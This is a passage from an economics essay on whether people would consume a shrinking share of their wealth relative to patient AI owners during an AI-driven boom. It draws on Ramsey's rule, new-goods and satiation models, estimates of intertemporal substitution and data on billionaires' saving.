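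New goods can greatly reduce the share of wealth that people consume each year. Under Ramsey's rule, someone with a curvature of 2 who earns 10% a year on their wealth consumes half of that income, or 5% of their wealth, and their consumption grows by 5% a year. If they expect the number of goods to grow by 3% a year, their best plan still has consumption of each good growing by 5%, so their total consumption must grow by 8%. Their wealth can support this only if they consume 2% of it a year. It then shrinks by 2% a year relative to the wealth of patient AIs, instead of 5%.

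This works only if people expect the new goods. A surprise invention raises the value of spending today and spending later by the same proportion, so the consumption rate stays at 5%. If someone had already reached a ceiling on spending, the arrival of new goods would raise their consumption. New goods can therefore narrow or widen the consumption gap, depending on whether people would otherwise have run out of things to want.

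There is some indirect evidence that people save in this way. People give up so much return to hold safe bonds instead of stocks that their marginal utility seems to fall steeply as they get richer. But when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, it seems to fall slowly. Expected new goods would explain the difference. Suppose the return exceeds people's discount rate by 4 percentage points, consumption grows by 2% a year and the number of goods grows by 1%. An economist who ignores new goods will divide 4 by 2 and estimate that the curvature of utility is 2. But consumption per good grows by only 1%, so the true curvature is 4.

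In the abstract of a later paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, Trammell claims that new goods make steeply diminishing marginal utility compatible with a high saving rate. But expensive habits or a wish to keep up with richer neighbours could produce the same pattern, and Trammell does not claim that new goods are the main explanation.

### When a market stops inventing

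People have to invent new goods, and a satiated society might not bother. *Secular Satiation* (Saint-Paul, 2017) models an economy in which people want only a limited amount of each good but have an unlimited taste for variety. If nobody can invent new goods, the economy can settle into one of two long-run states. In the non-satiated state, people stop building up capital once its return has fallen to their discount rate, although they would still enjoy consuming more. In the satiated state, they have as much of every existing good as they want. Patient people reach the satiated state if the economy can produce enough. Less patient people may also reach it if they start with a lot of capital.

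Once invention is possible, a planner who cared about everyone's well-being would never leave people satiated. Suppose there are 100 goods, and consuming a quantity c of any one gives utility c − c²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when c = 1. Everybody has one unit of each, so total utility is 50. The planner then takes away 1% of every good. Total utility falls by only 0.005, to 49.995, because the last bit of each good was worth almost nothing. This frees one unit of output a year. If the planner uses the first year's unit to invent a 101st good and later units to produce it, people gain 0.5 a year, a hundred times what they lost.

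A market may miss this opportunity. A company invents a product only if the expected profits are worth more than the cost of inventing it. Suppose a product would cost 15 to invent and earn 1 a year forever. Those profits are worth 20 at an interest rate of 5% but only 10 at a rate of 10%, so the company would invent the product only at the lower rate. Existing goods still sell at prices that reflect what they cost to make, so the company can't tell from prices that the resources used to make them are worth almost nothing to satiated buyers.

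Expectations about new products can be self-fulfilling. If people expect many, they save more, which lowers interest rates and makes inventing profitable. Lower saving by people who expect none keeps interest rates high, so few products appear. When people can also choose their working hours, Saint-Paul's model can produce either a "consumer society", in which people work and invent a lot, or a "leisure society", in which work dwindles towards zero and growth is slower.

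In Saint-Paul's model, the satiation trap doesn't stop consumption from growing if productivity keeps growing. Invention can't stay at zero forever, because accumulating capital would eventually lower interest rates enough to make research profitable. The economy may still follow a satiated path, where everyone has as much as they want of every existing good. But the number of goods, output and capital all grow at the same rate on that path, and consumption remains a constant fraction of capital. This assumes that a given amount of research always yields the same number of new products. If good ideas become harder to find, the number of goods would grow more slowly than wealth.

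### How fast would variety have to grow?

Suppose each person wants at most one unit of each good and can afford one of everything. Their spending is then the number of goods multiplied by the average price. If the number of goods grows at a rate n and the average price falls at a rate d, spending grows at n − d. If wealth grows faster than n − d, the consumption rate falls towards zero. If wealth grows more slowly, people will eventually be unable to afford one of everything, and the limits on each good will no longer hold down their spending.

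The table applies this to the earlier example of an owner with wealth of 100 who earns 30% and starts by consuming 3 a year. The average price falls by 20% a year throughout.

| Growth in the number of goods | Growth of spending | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −15% | 7% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 12% |
| 45% | 25% | 60% |
| 47% | 27% | 100% |

Variety can grow very quickly without doing much harm to people's long-run position, provided average prices also fall quickly. But the average includes new goods, which are often expensive. Suppose every product costs $1,000 when it first appears and then gets 20% cheaper each year, while the number of products grows by 25% a year. Although each product keeps getting cheaper, so many new ones arrive that the average price settles at about $556. Spending then grows by 25% a year instead of 5%, and the long-run loss is around 60% instead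 of 12%.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Anyone can now read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, but people still spend money on new books. In the paper's model, every good eventually becomes free, and people keep moving their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. The model sets total spending by assumption, so it explains how spending can continue as goods become free, but it doesn't predict whether spending would keep up with wealth.

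Many new products also replace old ones. Someone who buys a car stops paying for a horse, and a new pastime takes hours away from an old one. Only products that people add to what they already buy should count towards n, and because people's time is limited, there are fewer of these than there are inventions.

### Two centuries of new products

Over the past two centuries, American spending has shifted from food toward new goods and services. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* (Greenwood and Uysal, 2004) reports that agriculture accounted for 46% of US output and employed 74% of the population in 1800. By 2000 it made up 1.4% of output. Food took 44% of household budgets around 1900 and 15% a century later, by which time Americans were spending more on medical care than on food. Much of that care, from insulin to heart transplants, had not existed in 1900. Electricity also took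 up a growing share of budgets as companies kept introducing new appliances.

Greenwood and Uysal argue that with new goods, there is less need to assume that people reach a point where they want no more of the old ones. If each extra unit of food is worth less than the last, people will at some point prefer the first unit of something new to another unit of food, even though they would still like more food.

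Counting the new goods is much harder. The number of packaged food products rose from 2,000 in 1980 to about 10,800 by around the end of the century, but most of the additions were presumably closer to more of an existing good, like Trammell's bigger loaf, than to a new kind of good, like his smartphone. Some of the change was also just people buying what they used to make at home. Americans made 92% of their baked goods at home in 1900 and only 22% in 1965.

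A change in spending on leisure services is a more direct sign that new goods can undo satiation. Saint-Paul cites a study of household budgets which found that in 1968, this spending rose with income up to a point, then fell among richer households. In later data it no longer fell at higher incomes, probably because the range of leisure services had widened.

All this happened while incomes were growing slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* puts American growth at roughly 2% a year over the past 150 years. New goods evidently appeared fast enough to absorb most of that growth, but they might not appear fast enough to absorb growth of 27% a year.

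Computing is the best counterexample to the idea that people will always find enough new uses for a good to maintain spending on it as it gets cheaper. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, and people use computers for things nobody had thought of then. Yet prices have fallen fast enough that computing still accounts for only a few percent of GDP, and Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that its share has been falling. In their June 2026 conversation, Trammell offers what he calls a pessimistic version of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the computing power a given sum will buy), in which the value of a unit of computation halves every 18 months.

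That may be changing. Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a chip used to run AI models, cost more in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Smarter models make each hour of computing more valuable. Imas agreed that AI had given capital a new kind of use, and called the number of further uses "the ultimate question". But rising chip rents are weak evidence about people's consumption, because much of the demand comes from companies that use computing to produce something else. That demand may raise the return on investment without raising anyone's consumption rate.

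### Will AI widen variety fast enough?

In the spring of 2026, Imas and Trammell argued about whether new goods would keep spending from levelling off, though their main interest was how much of the world's income would still go to workers. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000. They notice that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song always takes a singer's time, and they predict that people will one day spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, singers get almost none of that income, mostly because people invented other things to buy.

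Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects people to spend a smaller share of their money on machine-made goods as these get cheap, and a larger share on human services. Imas's evidence is what very rich people buy today. Trammell responded in the comments that this can't settle the matter, because the rich can't buy goods that nobody has invented. By the same reasoning, the budget of a rich person in medieval England would be a poor guide to how an American living on $40,000 spends today. Imas replied that medieval buyers never had cheap machine-made alternatives, whereas today's rich have an enormous variety of them and still favour services from other people. Imas therefore thinks the new varieties will probably include many human services.

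They disagree less about total spending than about who will receive it, since both expect rich people to keep finding things to buy. Trammell's main argument about the speed of invention is that AI can do the inventing. Superintelligent machines could design a practically unlimited range of things, whereas a human performer can do only so much. He also cites the history of soda and oil. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as competitors brought out new drinks. Oil's share of GDP rose as production grew a thousandfold, because oil went from being a lamp fuel to being useful for cars, jets and plastics.

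But Trammell grants that no law guarantees new uses for whatever becomes plentiful. Where water is abundant, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The historical examples also concern how people divide their spending among products, not how much of their wealth they consume. And even if new products can be invented, people may not want them in addition to what they have. In his August essay, Trammell considers an economy that has grown by 30% a year for 25 years, making it roughly a thousand times larger, and says he has "no idea" how much people would then care about variety versus quantity.

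## How very high returns affect saving

If $100 invested today becomes $130 next year, an owner has one reason to save more and another to save less. Skipping a $100 dinner now would pay for $130 worth of dinners next year, or almost $1,400 worth in ten years. This encourages saving, and is called the substitution effect. But the same return also makes the owner richer. Someone with $1 million can spend $30,000 a year without drawing down the fortune if it earns 3%, and $300,000 if it earns 30%. Because they can afford more both now and later, and will probably want some of each, the higher return also encourages them to spend more today, which is called the income effect.

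High returns have one effect that raises the fraction of wealth people consume and another that lowers it. Which effect is stronger depends on curvature, γ, which is how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

### The consumption rate of a long-lived owner

Suppose an owner with constant curvature expects to live for a very long time, earns no wages and faces no risk. If their plan is the best one available, they can't gain by moving a dollar of consumption from this year to next. The dollar grows by r while it waits. Against that, the owner discounts the later benefit by ρ, and if their consumption is growing at a rate g, an extra dollar will be worth about γg less to them by then. Gain and cost balance when

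**r = ρ + γg**, so consumption grows at g = (r − ρ)/γ.

Consumption that grows at g needs a fund of C/(r − g). An owner who cares only about their own consumption has no other use for their money, so the fund is their whole fortune, W. The consumption rate C/W is therefore r − g, or

**c = (ρ + (γ − 1)r) / γ.**

Lujan (2025) derives nearly the same rule in *Consumption Theory*, a set of lecture notes, and splits it into an income effect and a substitution effect. When the rule is written as c = r − (r − ρ)/γ, the first r is the income effect and the subtracted term is the substitution effect. Higher curvature (γ) shrinks the substitution effect and does not change the income effect.

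The table shows the consumption rate for a discount rate of 1%. The last column shows how long the owner's wealth takes to halve relative to that of an owner who earns 30% and consumes nothing.

| Curvature | c at a 5% return | c at 10% | c at 30% | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 69 |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 4% | 10.7% | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7% | 20.3% | 3.4 |
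| 4 | 4% | 7.8% | 22.8% | 3 |

At a curvature of 1, the two effects cancel, and the owner consumes 1% of their wealth a year whatever the return. At a curvature of 2 and a return of 30%, they consume 15.5% of their wealth a year and reinvest the other 14.5%, slightly under half their income. Their fortune still doubles about every five years, so they would hardly notice a problem. But if people behaved like this and patient AIs consumed nothing, people who started with 90% of the world's wealth would own less than half of it after 14 years. If they started with 99%, this would take 30 years.

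The share of income consumed does not show how much faster an owner falls behind at high returns. For an owner with a curvature of 2, that share falls from 60% at a 5% return to 52% at a 30% return, so they save a larger share of their income. But they fall behind five times as fast, because their income is much larger relative to their wealth.

Patience makes little difference to consumption at these returns. If the same owner stopped discounting the future, their consumption rate would fall only from 15.5% to 15%. By the same formula, an AI that had a curvature of 2 and cared only about its own consumption would also consume 15% of its wealth a year, even if it didn't discount the future at all. A low discount rate therefore isn't enough to make an AI reinvest nearly everything. It would have to value each unit of a large gain in resources later nearly as much as each unit of a small gain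 now.

When curvature is below 1, the substitution effect is stronger and high returns reduce the consumption rate. With a 1% discount rate, an owner with a curvature of 0.9 consumes 0.56% of wealth a year at a 5% return and nothing at 10%. Above 10%, the formula gives a negative number and no best plan exists, because the owner could always do better by putting off consumption a little longer. Lujan calls the condition that rules this out "return impatience". At a 30% return and the same discount rate, anyone with a curvature below about 0.97 fails to meet it. Real people would eventually spend something, since they die and might doubt that their property is safe, but until then they would behave much like patient AIs.

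### Why a ceiling on spending reverses the result

In the table, the faster people's marginal utility falls, the more they consume now. Someone whose marginal utility falls quickly gains little from being vastly richer in twenty years than they are today. Since they will already be rich in later years, they would rather even out their consumption by shifting some of it to the present. If marginal utility fell extremely quickly (an extremely high curvature), they would consume their entire income.

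An actual ceiling on spending instead lowers the share of wealth people consume, but only if they are rich enough to reach it. Someone who never wants to spend more than $3 million a year consumes 3% of a $100 million fortune and 0.3% of a $1 billion one. At a 30% return, someone with a curvature of 2 and no ceiling would consume 15.5% of either fortune.

Below the ceiling, people may consume a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. If the return is again 30%, the bliss point is $3 million a year, utility is quadratic and the discount rate is 1%, a person with $7.5 million would consume about 20% of it in a year. That share would rise towards 30% as their wealth approached $10 million.

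So two people who both say extra money hardly matters to them could behave very differently. If one means that extra spending does a tiny bit of good, and the other that it does none, their consumption rates at a 30% return could be 20% and practically zero. I don't think anyone can tell these apart by introspection, which is one reason to look at what people do.

### How people respond when returns change

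Economists usually measure the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is how many percentage points faster consumption grows when the return rises by one point. In the simple model above it equals 1/γ, so an elasticity above 1 means the substitution effect is stronger.

Published estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution run from zero to above 2. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek 2015) collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant results, which raises the average by about 0.5. Correcting for this gives an average of zero for studies of whole economies and 0.3 to 0.4 for studies of people who own assets. Values above 0.8 don't fit most of the evidence. An elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4 corresponds to a curvature of about 2.5 to 3.3. At a 30% return and a 1% discount rate, people with this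 elasticity would consume 18% to 21% of their wealth a year.

Some later work points to even weaker substitution. A Federal Reserve paper, *Do Households Substitute Intertemporally?* (2025), examines ten kinds of economic shock, some of which moved real interest rates a lot for a long time. It finds no sign that households changed the timing of their consumption in response. Changes in expected income explain almost all of the changes in their consumption.

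Michael Best and co-authors (2020) used British mortgages to estimate how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Lenders charge a higher rate on the entire loan once it passes certain fractions of the home's value, such as 75%. Suppose a couple with a £200,000 home want to borrow £151,000, and the rate is a quarter of a point lower at £150,000. By putting in another £1,000 now, they save roughly £400 a year in interest, a return of about 40%. Borrowers who are more willing to shift consumption will cut their loans by more to reach the threshold. Best and co-authors estimated an elasticity of only about 0.1, which, taken literally, implies a curvature of 10 and a consumption rate of 27% at a 30% return. This is one of the few studies in which ordinary people could earn returns that high, but only on small sums and for a few years.

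Evidence on business owners points the other way. In *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution using Dividend Tax News Shocks* (2024), Holm, Jamilov and colleagues study a Norwegian reform that raised the tax on dividends from zero to 28%. The government announced it in 2004 and it took effect in 2006, so owners had time to react. Those who relied on dividends increased their spending by about 6% in 2004, compared with business owners who received none, and later cut it by about 5%. If the income effect were stronger, they would have cut their spending as soon as they expected lower returns. The researchers' model puts the elasticity at around 1.6, or a curvature of about 0.6. They also cite a study of a Danish wealth-tax reform that implies elasticities of 2 to 4 for the richest households.

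With a curvature that low and a 30% return, someone with forty years to live would consume about 0.02% of their wealth in the first year and postpone almost all their spending until near the end of their life. If people under abundance behaved like these owners, the consumption gap would be very small for decades.

Holm and colleagues suggest that the elasticity rises with wealth. Mortgage borrowers are mostly not very rich, and the rich spend more of their money on luxuries, which are easier to postpone than necessities. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havránek, Horváth and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that people in richer countries shift their consumption more in response to returns, as do rich households and asset owners within a country. This matters a great deal because abundance would make almost everyone rich by present standards. But people willing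 to postpone consumption are also more likely to build up a business, so the pattern may arise more because such people get rich than because wealth makes people more willing to wait. The Norwegian owners could also escape the tax by taking money out of their companies before 2006. The model allows for tax avoidance, but a rush to beat that deadline is not the same as a lasting response to lower returns.

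Ring's *Wealth Taxation and Household Saving*, another Norwegian study, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares households on either side of boundaries where the wealth tax changes. A wealth tax works like a cut in the return, and each extra krone of tax led households to save 3.76 kroner more a year. That suggests the income effect is stronger, so higher returns would make people save less. However, households paid for the extra saving mainly by earning more from their jobs, which they could not do once machines had taken over paid work.

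Two experiments in poorer countries randomly assigned savers different interest rates. For Karlan and Zinman's *Price and control elasticities of demand for savings* (2018), a Philippine bank made 10,000 door-to-door offers of a savings account, and the rate had no detectable effect on how much people saved in it. In rural Kenya, Simone Schaner offered couples accounts paying 0, 4, 12 or 20% for six months. According to J-PAL's *Interest Rate Subsidies and Savings Behavior in Kenya*, 31% of people opened an individual account at a zero rate, and 20% interest raised this by 17 percentage points. The USC Schaeffer Center reports that people in the 20% group were earning $18 a month more three to four years later, although the average interest payment had been only about $0.50. A gain that large can't have come from the interest itself. The high rate seems to have led people to start saving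 or investing, an effect the consumption formula leaves out.

None of this evidence comes close to testing a 30% return on a whole fortune for decades. A low elasticity also doesn't necessarily imply high curvature. People whose consumption growth doesn't respond to interest rates may strongly prefer smooth consumption, in which case a jump in returns should make them spend far more straight away, or they may simply not pay attention. Someone who keeps spending $60,000 a year while their investments earn 30% will reinvest most of the gain by accident. Both kinds of people would have an elasticity near zero, but the first would have a very high consumption rate and the second a falling one. Inattention would probably wear off as fortunes doubled every few years, though it could take a while.

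### Robots and ballerinas

The formula also assumes a single return. Trammell's example in the interview with Patel shows why this would fail in an automated economy. One robot turns into a hundred within a year, but the number of ballerinas stays the same. Suppose a ballet ticket costs one robot today and a hundred robots next year. Someone who skips a performance and invests the robot will have a hundred robots in a year, enough to buy one ticket. Their return is 9,900% measured in robots but zero measured in ballet tickets.

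Trammell's explanation is that an extra performance may be worth as much to people next year as it is now, while an extra robot is worth far less by then. Standard models leave this out because they treat all output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into capital.

Suppose people wanted only human performances, and the number of performances never changed. Prices would have to adjust until people were content to watch the same number every year. Consumption growth, g, would then be zero, so by r = ρ + γg the return measured in performances would equal the discount rate of 1%. The consumption rate would also be 1%, whatever the curvature, even though the return measured in robots would be enormous.

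Most people would want both machine-made goods and human-provided services. Suppose the return is 30% in machine-made goods and 1% in human services, and an owner with a curvature of 2 always spends a fixed fraction of their budget on each. Their effective return is the average of the two, weighted by those fractions. If they spend 40% on human services, it is 18.4%, and they consume 9.7% of their wealth a year. If they spend 80%, it is 6.8%, and they consume 3.9%. Wanting things that robots can't supply therefore lowers this owner's consumption rate, because the boom makes them richer by less than the 30% return suggests.

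Imas takes the opposite view in the interview. He argues that if people have as much as they want of what capital can produce, returns on capital will fall, and the rich will consume more because they have less reason to invest. This is right if the substitution effect is stronger than the income effect, as it seems to be for the Norwegian business owners. But if the curvature is above 1, lower returns make the rich consume a smaller fraction of their wealth.

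### Saving before the boom

People who expect very fast growth to make them much richer soon may want to save less and spend some of the money in advance. By the same equation as before, someone with a curvature of 2 who expected their consumption to grow by 30% a year would need a return of 61% to be content to wait. Chow and co-authors (2024) built a model on this logic in which advanced AI brings either explosive growth or human extinction. Both prospects give people less reason to save, so expecting advanced AI soon raises long-term interest rates.

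For people who live on wages, Lujan points out that higher returns also reduce the present value of future wages, which can outweigh both of the other effects. In one of his examples, a worker with no savings and slowly rising pay would consume 75% more if the interest rate fell from 4% to 3%. A rise in the rate would make them consume less. The prospect of losing wages altogether matters even more. Under the formula, a worker with no savings, a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 1%, who earns $50,000 a year and can invest at 5%, would consume $30,000 a year if they expected the wages to last forever, but less than $12,000 if they expected them to stop in ten years. Hardly anyone saves that much, so workers would probably enter the boom with much less capital than if they had followed the formula.

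Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a competitive motive for saving. In this model, workers' wages go to whoever controls the AI systems that replace them, and a household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Every household therefore has a reason to save more than the others before AI arrives. Since they all do this, none gets a larger share, and they have all given up consumption for nothing. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. One-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, against about 3% without this competition, because lenders must be compensated for giving up a claim on future AI labour.

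The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the amount of AI labour is fixed. In reality, savings would help to pay for data centres and chips, which would bring more advanced AI, and bring it sooner. The extra saving would then raise everyone's later consumption, so it might not be a mistake even collectively. Faster arrival is not obviously good if the AI is unsafe, but that is a separate worry. The model leaves out the effect of saving on AI development by taking people's beliefs about the arrival date as given.

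A race of this kind would leave people with more capital when the boom begins, but it would not necessarily continue afterwards. In the model, each household saves because it expects to keep the reward. That motive is different from wanting to protect humanity's share of wealth against patient AIs. If one family cut its consumption rate from 15% to 1%, it would become far richer than its neighbours, but the effect on humanity's total share would at first be too small to notice. People who cared only about that total would each be tempted to leave the saving to someone else.

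## What the very wealthy spend and save

The very rich come closer to living in abundance than anyone else. They can already have as much as they want of most ordinary goods, and many have seen their wealth multiply within a decade or two. By the formula for a long-lived owner, someone with a curvature of 2 and a 10% return would consume 5.5% of their wealth a year. The 400 richest American households probably consume less than 2%. If everyone consumed that small a share under abundance, people's wealth would fall behind that of patient AIs much more slowly than the formula implies. But most people who became rich in an AI boom would not have founded a company or spent decades building a fortune, and they might spend quite differently.

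### How to count what someone saves

Nobody keeps good records of what billionaires consume, so researchers have to infer it from income and wealth. As the White House's *What Is the Average Federal Individual Income Tax Rate on the Wealthiest* (2021) explains, a common reference point is Haig-Simons income, which is a family's consumption plus its taxes plus the change in its wealth. It follows that

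**consumption = income − taxes − change in wealth.**

Income here has to include unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of things the owner hasn't sold. Take a founder with shares worth $1 billion who receives $10 million in dividends, pays no tax and spends $8 million, while the shares rise in value by $80 million. The founder has saved 20% of income ($2 million of $10 million) if we ignore the gain, and 91% ($82 million of $90 million) if we count it. Either way, the founder has spent 0.8% of their wealth.

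Much of the disagreement about whether the rich save more is about which of these two saving rates to use. The 20% rate may better describe what the founder decided to do, especially if the gain came as a surprise, but the 91% rate better describes how fast the fortune is growing, which is what matters in a contest with patient AIs.

Rising share prices can also lower the consumption rate without any change in behaviour. If investors become willing to pay twice as much for the same dividends, the founder's shares double in value. A founder who still spends $8 million a year now consumes half the fraction of their wealth that they did before, though the company produces no more. High share prices may explain some of the apparent frugality of today's rich.

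### Saving rates and rising asset prices

Saving rates rise steeply with income. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) used three American surveys. One deliberately included many rich households and recorded what each owned and owed in 1983 and 1989. From these records, they calculated each household's saving rate by dividing its average yearly increase in wealth by its income. Among households headed by someone in their forties, the median saving rate was 1% for the bottom fifth by income, 24% for the top fifth, 37% for the top 5% and 51% for the top 1%.

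People save more in an unusually good year, so high earners could show higher saving rates even if permanently rich people saved no larger a share of their income than anyone else. Dynan and colleagues therefore also sorted households by signs of lasting income, such as education or earnings from years earlier. Saving rates still rose with income, reaching about 46% for the top 1% when households were sorted by earlier income. This rate doesn't show how much the top 1% consumed, because some of their income went on taxes and the increase in wealth counted as saving included unrealised gains that the income figure left out.

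Later work with tax records also finds high saving at the top. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) estimated American saving rates by wealth back to 1917. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2025) reports their estimates for 2001 to 2012 as 35–38% of income for the wealthiest 1% and 7–15% for the next 9%. If a household in the top 1% has an income equal to 8% of its wealth, pays a third of that income in tax and saves 36% of it, it consumes about 2.5% of its wealth a year.

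*The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) traces household saving through banks and funds using tax records from 1963 to 2019. It finds that saving by the top 1% has surged since the 1980s and become comparable to the flow of foreign savings into the United States. A Harvard Magazine article with the same title describes related work by the same economists that compares people born in the same decade. The top tenth of earners in each group saved 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than the rest, so high earners can't be saving more just because many of them are middle-aged and preparing for retirement. These figures are about income, so they can't be used to calculate consumption as a share of wealth without data on the savers' wealth.

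The wealthy save a smaller share of their income when economists leave out capital gains. Andreas Fagereng, Martin Holm, Benjamin Moll and Gisle Natvik studied administrative records covering Norwegian households from 2005 to 2015 and found that the share of income saved was roughly the same at most levels of wealth without capital gains, but rose steeply with wealth when gains were included. They call this "saving by holding" because rich households own assets that keep rising in price and mostly don't sell them to pay for more consumption. Van Langenhove finds a similar pattern in the United States, where capital gains make up over 80% of saving by the wealthiest tenth. In Sweden, Bach, Calvet and Sodini found that richer people consumed a larger share of their income excluding gains.

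*Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compared Americans' wealth in 2022, including pensions, with their lifetime earnings. The ratio of wealth to lifetime earnings rose steeply only among the top tenths of lifetime earners. Excluding unrealised capital gains made the rise smaller but didn't eliminate it.

If the Norwegian pattern held in an AI boom, the consumption rate would depend on how owners received their returns. A 30% return entirely from rising share prices might raise consumption very little, while the same return paid in cash could raise it a lot. The formula for a long-lived owner gives the same consumption in both cases.

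Saez and Zucman could not follow individual households, so they compared the wealth of the top 1% in one year with that of the top 1% in the next, although some households had left the group and others had joined. Van Langenhove argues that this makes saving rates look much too low, and follows the same households over time instead. By that method, the wealthiest tenth of Americans save 53% of their after-tax income, counting gains and inheritances as income.

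But Van Langenhove's method assigns households to the wealthiest tenth by what they own at the end of each period. That group includes people who have just got there through lucky investments, and excludes people who have dropped out through bad luck or heavy spending. Grouping households by their wealth at the start of each period would be a better way to predict how today's rich would fare against patient AIs.

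### The 400 richest households

The best recent evidence on billionaires comes from *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025), which matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns and those of their businesses. From 2018 to 2020, the average household in roughly this group had $8 billion in wealth. Its wages, some capital gains and its share of business profits came to 5.6% of its wealth a year, but the businesses kept most of the profits. The income on its own tax return, including gains on shares it had sold, was only $189 million a year, or 2.4% of its wealth. After individual taxes, it had about $139 million left, or 1.7%.

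| | Average wealth | Reported income after individual taxes | As a share of wealth | Charitable giving as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 richest | $20.8 billion | $276 million | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Next 300 | $3.8 billion | $93 million | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The third column is a rough limit on how much these households could consume each year without borrowing or spending cash they already had. They probably consumed less, since some of the money went to charity or into new investments. Balkir and colleagues treat consumption as zero in some of their calculations because it is so small compared with the growth of these fortunes. However, some billionaires may exceed the limit, because they can borrow against their shares instead of selling them and their companies may pay for things like private jets. Sellers also receive the full sale price of an asset, but their tax returns show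 only the gain.

The Haig-Simons formula can't give a more precise answer here because a 1% error in Forbes's estimate of an $8 billion fortune is $80 million, which could be more than the household consumes in a year.

If people consumed 1.7% of their wealth a year and patient AIs consumed nothing, people who started with 90% of the world's wealth would hold more than half of the world's wealth for about 129 years, compared with 73 years if they consumed 3%. Their share would still shrink towards zero at either rate. But the 100 richest households were five and a half times as rich as the next 300 and reported only three times as much income after tax. If consumption also rose more slowly than wealth, people would consume a smaller and smaller fraction of their wealth as they got richer, and their share might eventually stop shrinking.

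A rate this low is hard to explain if billionaires care only about their own consumption. At a 10% return and a 1% discount rate, the consumption formula gives 1.7% only if curvature is about 1.1, but the estimates for people who own assets implied 2.5 to 3.3. Billionaires may have unusual tastes, or they may want their wealth for something other than consumption.

### What the money is for

The simplest explanation for why the rich save more, that they are more patient, doesn't fit the evidence well. People who save for their own later consumption should eventually spend those savings. In a simple model by Dynan and colleagues, where rich households differ from poor ones only in being more patient, the rich save 12.5% of their income when young, compared with 5.4% for the poor. When old, the rich spend 16% more than their income, compared with 8% for the poor. But in Dynan and colleagues'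 surveys, rich elderly households showed little sign of running down their wealth.

Fear of misfortune doesn't explain the largest fortunes either. In the same model, households risk large medical bills near the end of life, which gives poor households more reason to save than rich ones because the bills are larger relative to their income. When a safety net covers the bills of households that have no money left, the poor save nothing, which is closer to what they actually do. Precaution might well explain why a doctor saves more than a cleaner, but a fortune of $8 billion is far more than anyone needs for medical bills.

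A wish to leave money to children better explains why the rich save so much. Successful people can expect their children to earn less than they did, which gives them a reason to save that poorer parents lack. When Dynan and colleagues add this motive to the model, rich households hardly spend down their wealth in old age. But if children were the main reason the rich save, rich people without children should spend much more than rich parents do, especially late in life.

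The economist Christopher Carroll has argued that the richest households save more than can be explained by any model in which wealth only pays for future consumption, whether their own or their heirs'. In Carroll's alternative, people also value wealth for itself, and its marginal value falls more slowly than that of consumption.

To see how this works, imagine someone dividing a sum of money between consumption, C, and wealth they will never spend, S, both in millions of dollars. Consumption has a curvature of 2 and gives utility −1/C, while unspent wealth gives utility ln(S + 1). The best division makes the last dollar equally valuable in either use, so 1/C² = 1/(S + 1), or

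**C = √(S + 1).**

In this example, someone with $1 million or less consumes all of it. Someone with $109 million consumes $10 million, or 9%, and someone with $10.1 billion consumes $100 million, or 1%. People always want to consume more, but they consume a smaller fraction of their money as they get richer because their desire for more consumption fades faster than their desire for more wealth.

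If people started by consuming 3% of their wealth a year and their consumption then rose with the square root of their wealth, they would eventually have 51% less wealth than an owner who consumed nothing if both earned a 10% return, and 19% less if both earned 30%. If they kept consuming 3% of their wealth every year, the gap would approach 100%.

Carroll's model doesn't depend on why people value wealth. They might enjoy watching their wealth grow, or they might want the power and status that come with it. Either motive would lead them to save in the same way today, but perhaps not if AI made goods very cheap. Someone who wanted to be richer than other people might stop caring about accumulating more if everyone became rich together, or might save even more to stay ahead.

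Founders may save rather than spend because they want to keep control of their companies. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits as dividends and spend the money, but seems to prefer that it build more data centres. According to Balkir and colleagues, listed companies owned by the richest 400 paid out only 19% of their pre-tax profits as dividends, and their private corporations paid out about 7%. Founders could also raise money to spend by selling shares, but they would have to pay tax and would usually give up votes. To test whether founders care more about control or wealth, we could look at those who have sold their companies, and those whose special voting shares let them sell most of their stake and stay in charge. If control is the main reason, founders who have sold their companies should start consuming much more once they no longer have a company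 to run.

These motives could be rare among people in general and still be common among billionaires, because people who consume less of their wealth are more likely to become billionaires. Suppose two founders each start with $100 million and earn 20% a year, compounded continuously, for twenty years. If one consumes 1% of their wealth a year and the other 8%, they end up with about $4.5 billion and $1.1 billion. If it takes $2 billion to get on a list of billionaires, only the first founder makes it, even if half of all founders consume 8%. People differ enough in how much they save for this to matter. Among Swedes with positive net worth, Bach and colleagues found that yearly saving, excluding capital gains, had a standard deviation of nearly 60% of wealth, although some of that variation must come from people with so little wealth that even a small sum is a large percentage of it.

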